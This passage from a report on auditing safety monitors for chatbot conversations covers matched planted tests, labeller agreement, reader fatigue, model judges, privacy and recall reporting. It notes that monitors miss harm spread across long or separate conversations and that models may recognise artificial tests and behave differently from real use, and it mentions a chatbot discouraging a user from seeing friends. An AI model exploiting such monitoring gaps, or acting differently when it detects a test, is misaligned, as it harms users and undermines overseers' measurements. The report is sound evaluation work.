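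Neither version covers cumulative harm, which has no single exchange to move. For the man whose chatbot discouraged him from seeing friends, testers could write ten mildly discouraging replies and spread them over 20, 100 or 200 turns. The number of discouraging replies would stay the same while their share of the conversation fell, although people might reasonably disagree about whether ten such replies in 200 turns are still harmful.

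Like other planted tests, matched tests cover only the examples someone chose, so the audit still needs natural samples. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly uses constructed tests and natural samples for different purposes when testing models' behaviour. OpenAI found that models especially prone to reasoning about how a test would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of monitors, a matched test could reliably show which of two monitors handles long conversations better but give the wrong recall for both. This risk is greatest for a monitor such as Claude's self-assessment, because the model under test might recognise that a conversation is artificial.

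### Labels on long transcripts

All of these calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. The table shows published agreement figures, including some from studies described earlier.

| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin and Swanda | Three people | Test requests, for non-violent crime | All three agreed on 69.9% |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three language models | The same requests | All three agreed on 91.6% |
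| Berlin and Swanda | Three people | Test requests, for harassment | All three agreed on 95.7% |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three language models | The same requests | All three agreed on 96.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | A person and a model | Single turns containing profanity | 90.9% (kappa 0.62) |
| Microsoft's eight behaviours | A person and a model | Single replies | 92.4% |
| *CompanionSafe* | People and a model | Conversations of up to seven exchanges | Kappa 0.95 |
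| Oxford misuse benchmark | Two models | The message where harm begins in an agent's transcript | 67.5% |

Most of these figures come from single messages or short conversations, and none shows whether people become less accurate as transcripts get longer. The low figure for identifying where harm begins suggests that measurements of delay and timely recall will be less reliable than measurements of whether a conversation was harmful.

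Berlin and Swanda conclude that models follow a long written definition more faithfully than people do, because people can't keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind. That is plausible, but the rule on piracy may explain much of the gap on non-violent crime. Three of their four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film, although the constitution covered piracy, and they count 100 similar cases among the 392 requests. The three people disagreed on only about 118 requests in total, so a short reminder about piracy might have removed most of those disagreements.

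Readers who tire during long transcripts could hide a real decline in recall. Suppose a monitor catches half of all harmful conversations at every length, 100 out of 200 in each length band. Readers confirm all 100 catches because the flag shows them where to look. Among the unflagged conversations, they find 95 of the 100 harmful ones when the transcripts are short but only 70 when they are long. Measured recall is then 51% in the short band and 59% in the long one, so the monitor appears to improve with length. If its true recall had instead fallen from 50% to 42%, measured recall would have stayed at about 51%.

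The operator can measure how often readers miss harm by giving them the same planted exchanges it uses to test the monitor. If readers find 95% of them in short transcripts and 70% in long ones, the operator can correct its count of misses, as long as the planted harm is about as hard to spot as real harm. Readers should not know which conversations the monitor flagged. Splitting a long transcript into overlapping parts for different readers would reduce fatigue, but someone still has to read the whole conversation to find cumulative harm.

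Model judges avoid the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but they may miss the same things as the monitor. A judge that reads 200 turns at once could miss a harmful passage among the harmless text, just as a guard model does. Zhang and colleagues' 78% has this weakness because it is recall relative to another classifier. According to Business Standard, Anthropic also sees a risk that model judges will overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models from the same company. A judge may also rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

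Anthropic's guidance for wellbeing tests advises researchers to check judges against human experts, publish the agreement, and avoid having a model grade itself or related models. Avoiding this is difficult even for Anthropic, which uses its own models, along with human review, to grade pre-release tests of Claude, including tests with long conversations. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies for this reason, but those models could still all give the same wrong label. A recall audit should test the judge, as well as the monitor, on the planted exchanges at every length, and the judge should read long conversations both in parts and whole.

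### Private conversations and harm that spans several

Platforms can show reviewers random public posts without much difficulty, but chatbot conversations are private. To find harmful conversations that a monitor missed, reviewers have to read ones the operator had no reason to suspect. These may contain medical details, confessions or family arguments, and 99 out of 100 may be harmless.

Removing names and other identifying details helps protect users' privacy, although the events described in a 200-turn conversation can still identify someone. An operator could also let a model read everything and show people only the conversations it selects, but then the audit can't find harm that the model misses. Asking users for permission is fairer to them but biases the sample. Suppose a monitor catches 60 harmful conversations and misses 40, and users in the missed ones are half as likely as other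 unflagged users to let their conversations be read. The audit would estimate 20 misses, so recall would appear to be 75% instead of 60%. The operator can't correct this from the sample, because it doesn't know which of the users who refused were in harmful conversations.

Public collections of conversations avoid the need to read customers' chats. Berlin and Swanda used them, as did Zeng and colleagues. But these collections are a poor source of long conversations. The one that Zeng and colleagues studied averages fewer than two user turns per conversation, and they warn that its rates describe people testing chatbots rather than ordinary use. The most workable approach may be to have a few people read a small random sample of unflagged conversations, under strict rules on access and deletion, and to use matched tests for most of the evidence about length.

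Some harm is visible only across several conversations. If the man in the earlier example had started a new chat each evening, readers might have labelled every chat harmless, and the audit would not have recorded a miss. To detect this pattern, auditors have to sample users and read all their messages over several weeks. The 237 Character.AI users who donated their histories had exchanged almost 2,000 messages each on average. At that volume, finding 96 harmed users would mean reading nearly 200,000 messages even if every sampled user had been harmed, and many times more at realistic rates of harm. Reading weeks of someone's messages is also far more intrusive than reading one chat.

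Volunteers who agree to share several weeks of conversations are probably the only practical source of data for such an audit. The data would show whether this kind of harm exists and whether the monitor ever catches it, but probably wouldn't be enough to estimate the monitor's recall to within 10 percentage points.

### Figures for a recall report

Many safety tests publish much less than an audit like this would produce. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce their results to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe the harm is. A credible report on a monitor's recall would contain:

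- the definition of harm, and who or what applied it
- for each length band, the number of flagged and unflagged conversations that people read, and the number of harmful ones they found in each group
- recall by conversation and by turn in each band, with confidence intervals that allow for clustering
- the false alarm rate on harmless conversations of the same length, at the threshold in live use
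- recall for each kind and severity of harm
- the delay between onset and flag, or timely recall if the monitor blocks replies
- the results of a matched test at several lengths
- the agreement between labellers, and the share of planted exchanges they found, at each length
- the share of traffic that the audit could not sample, and the number of conversations the monitor cut short
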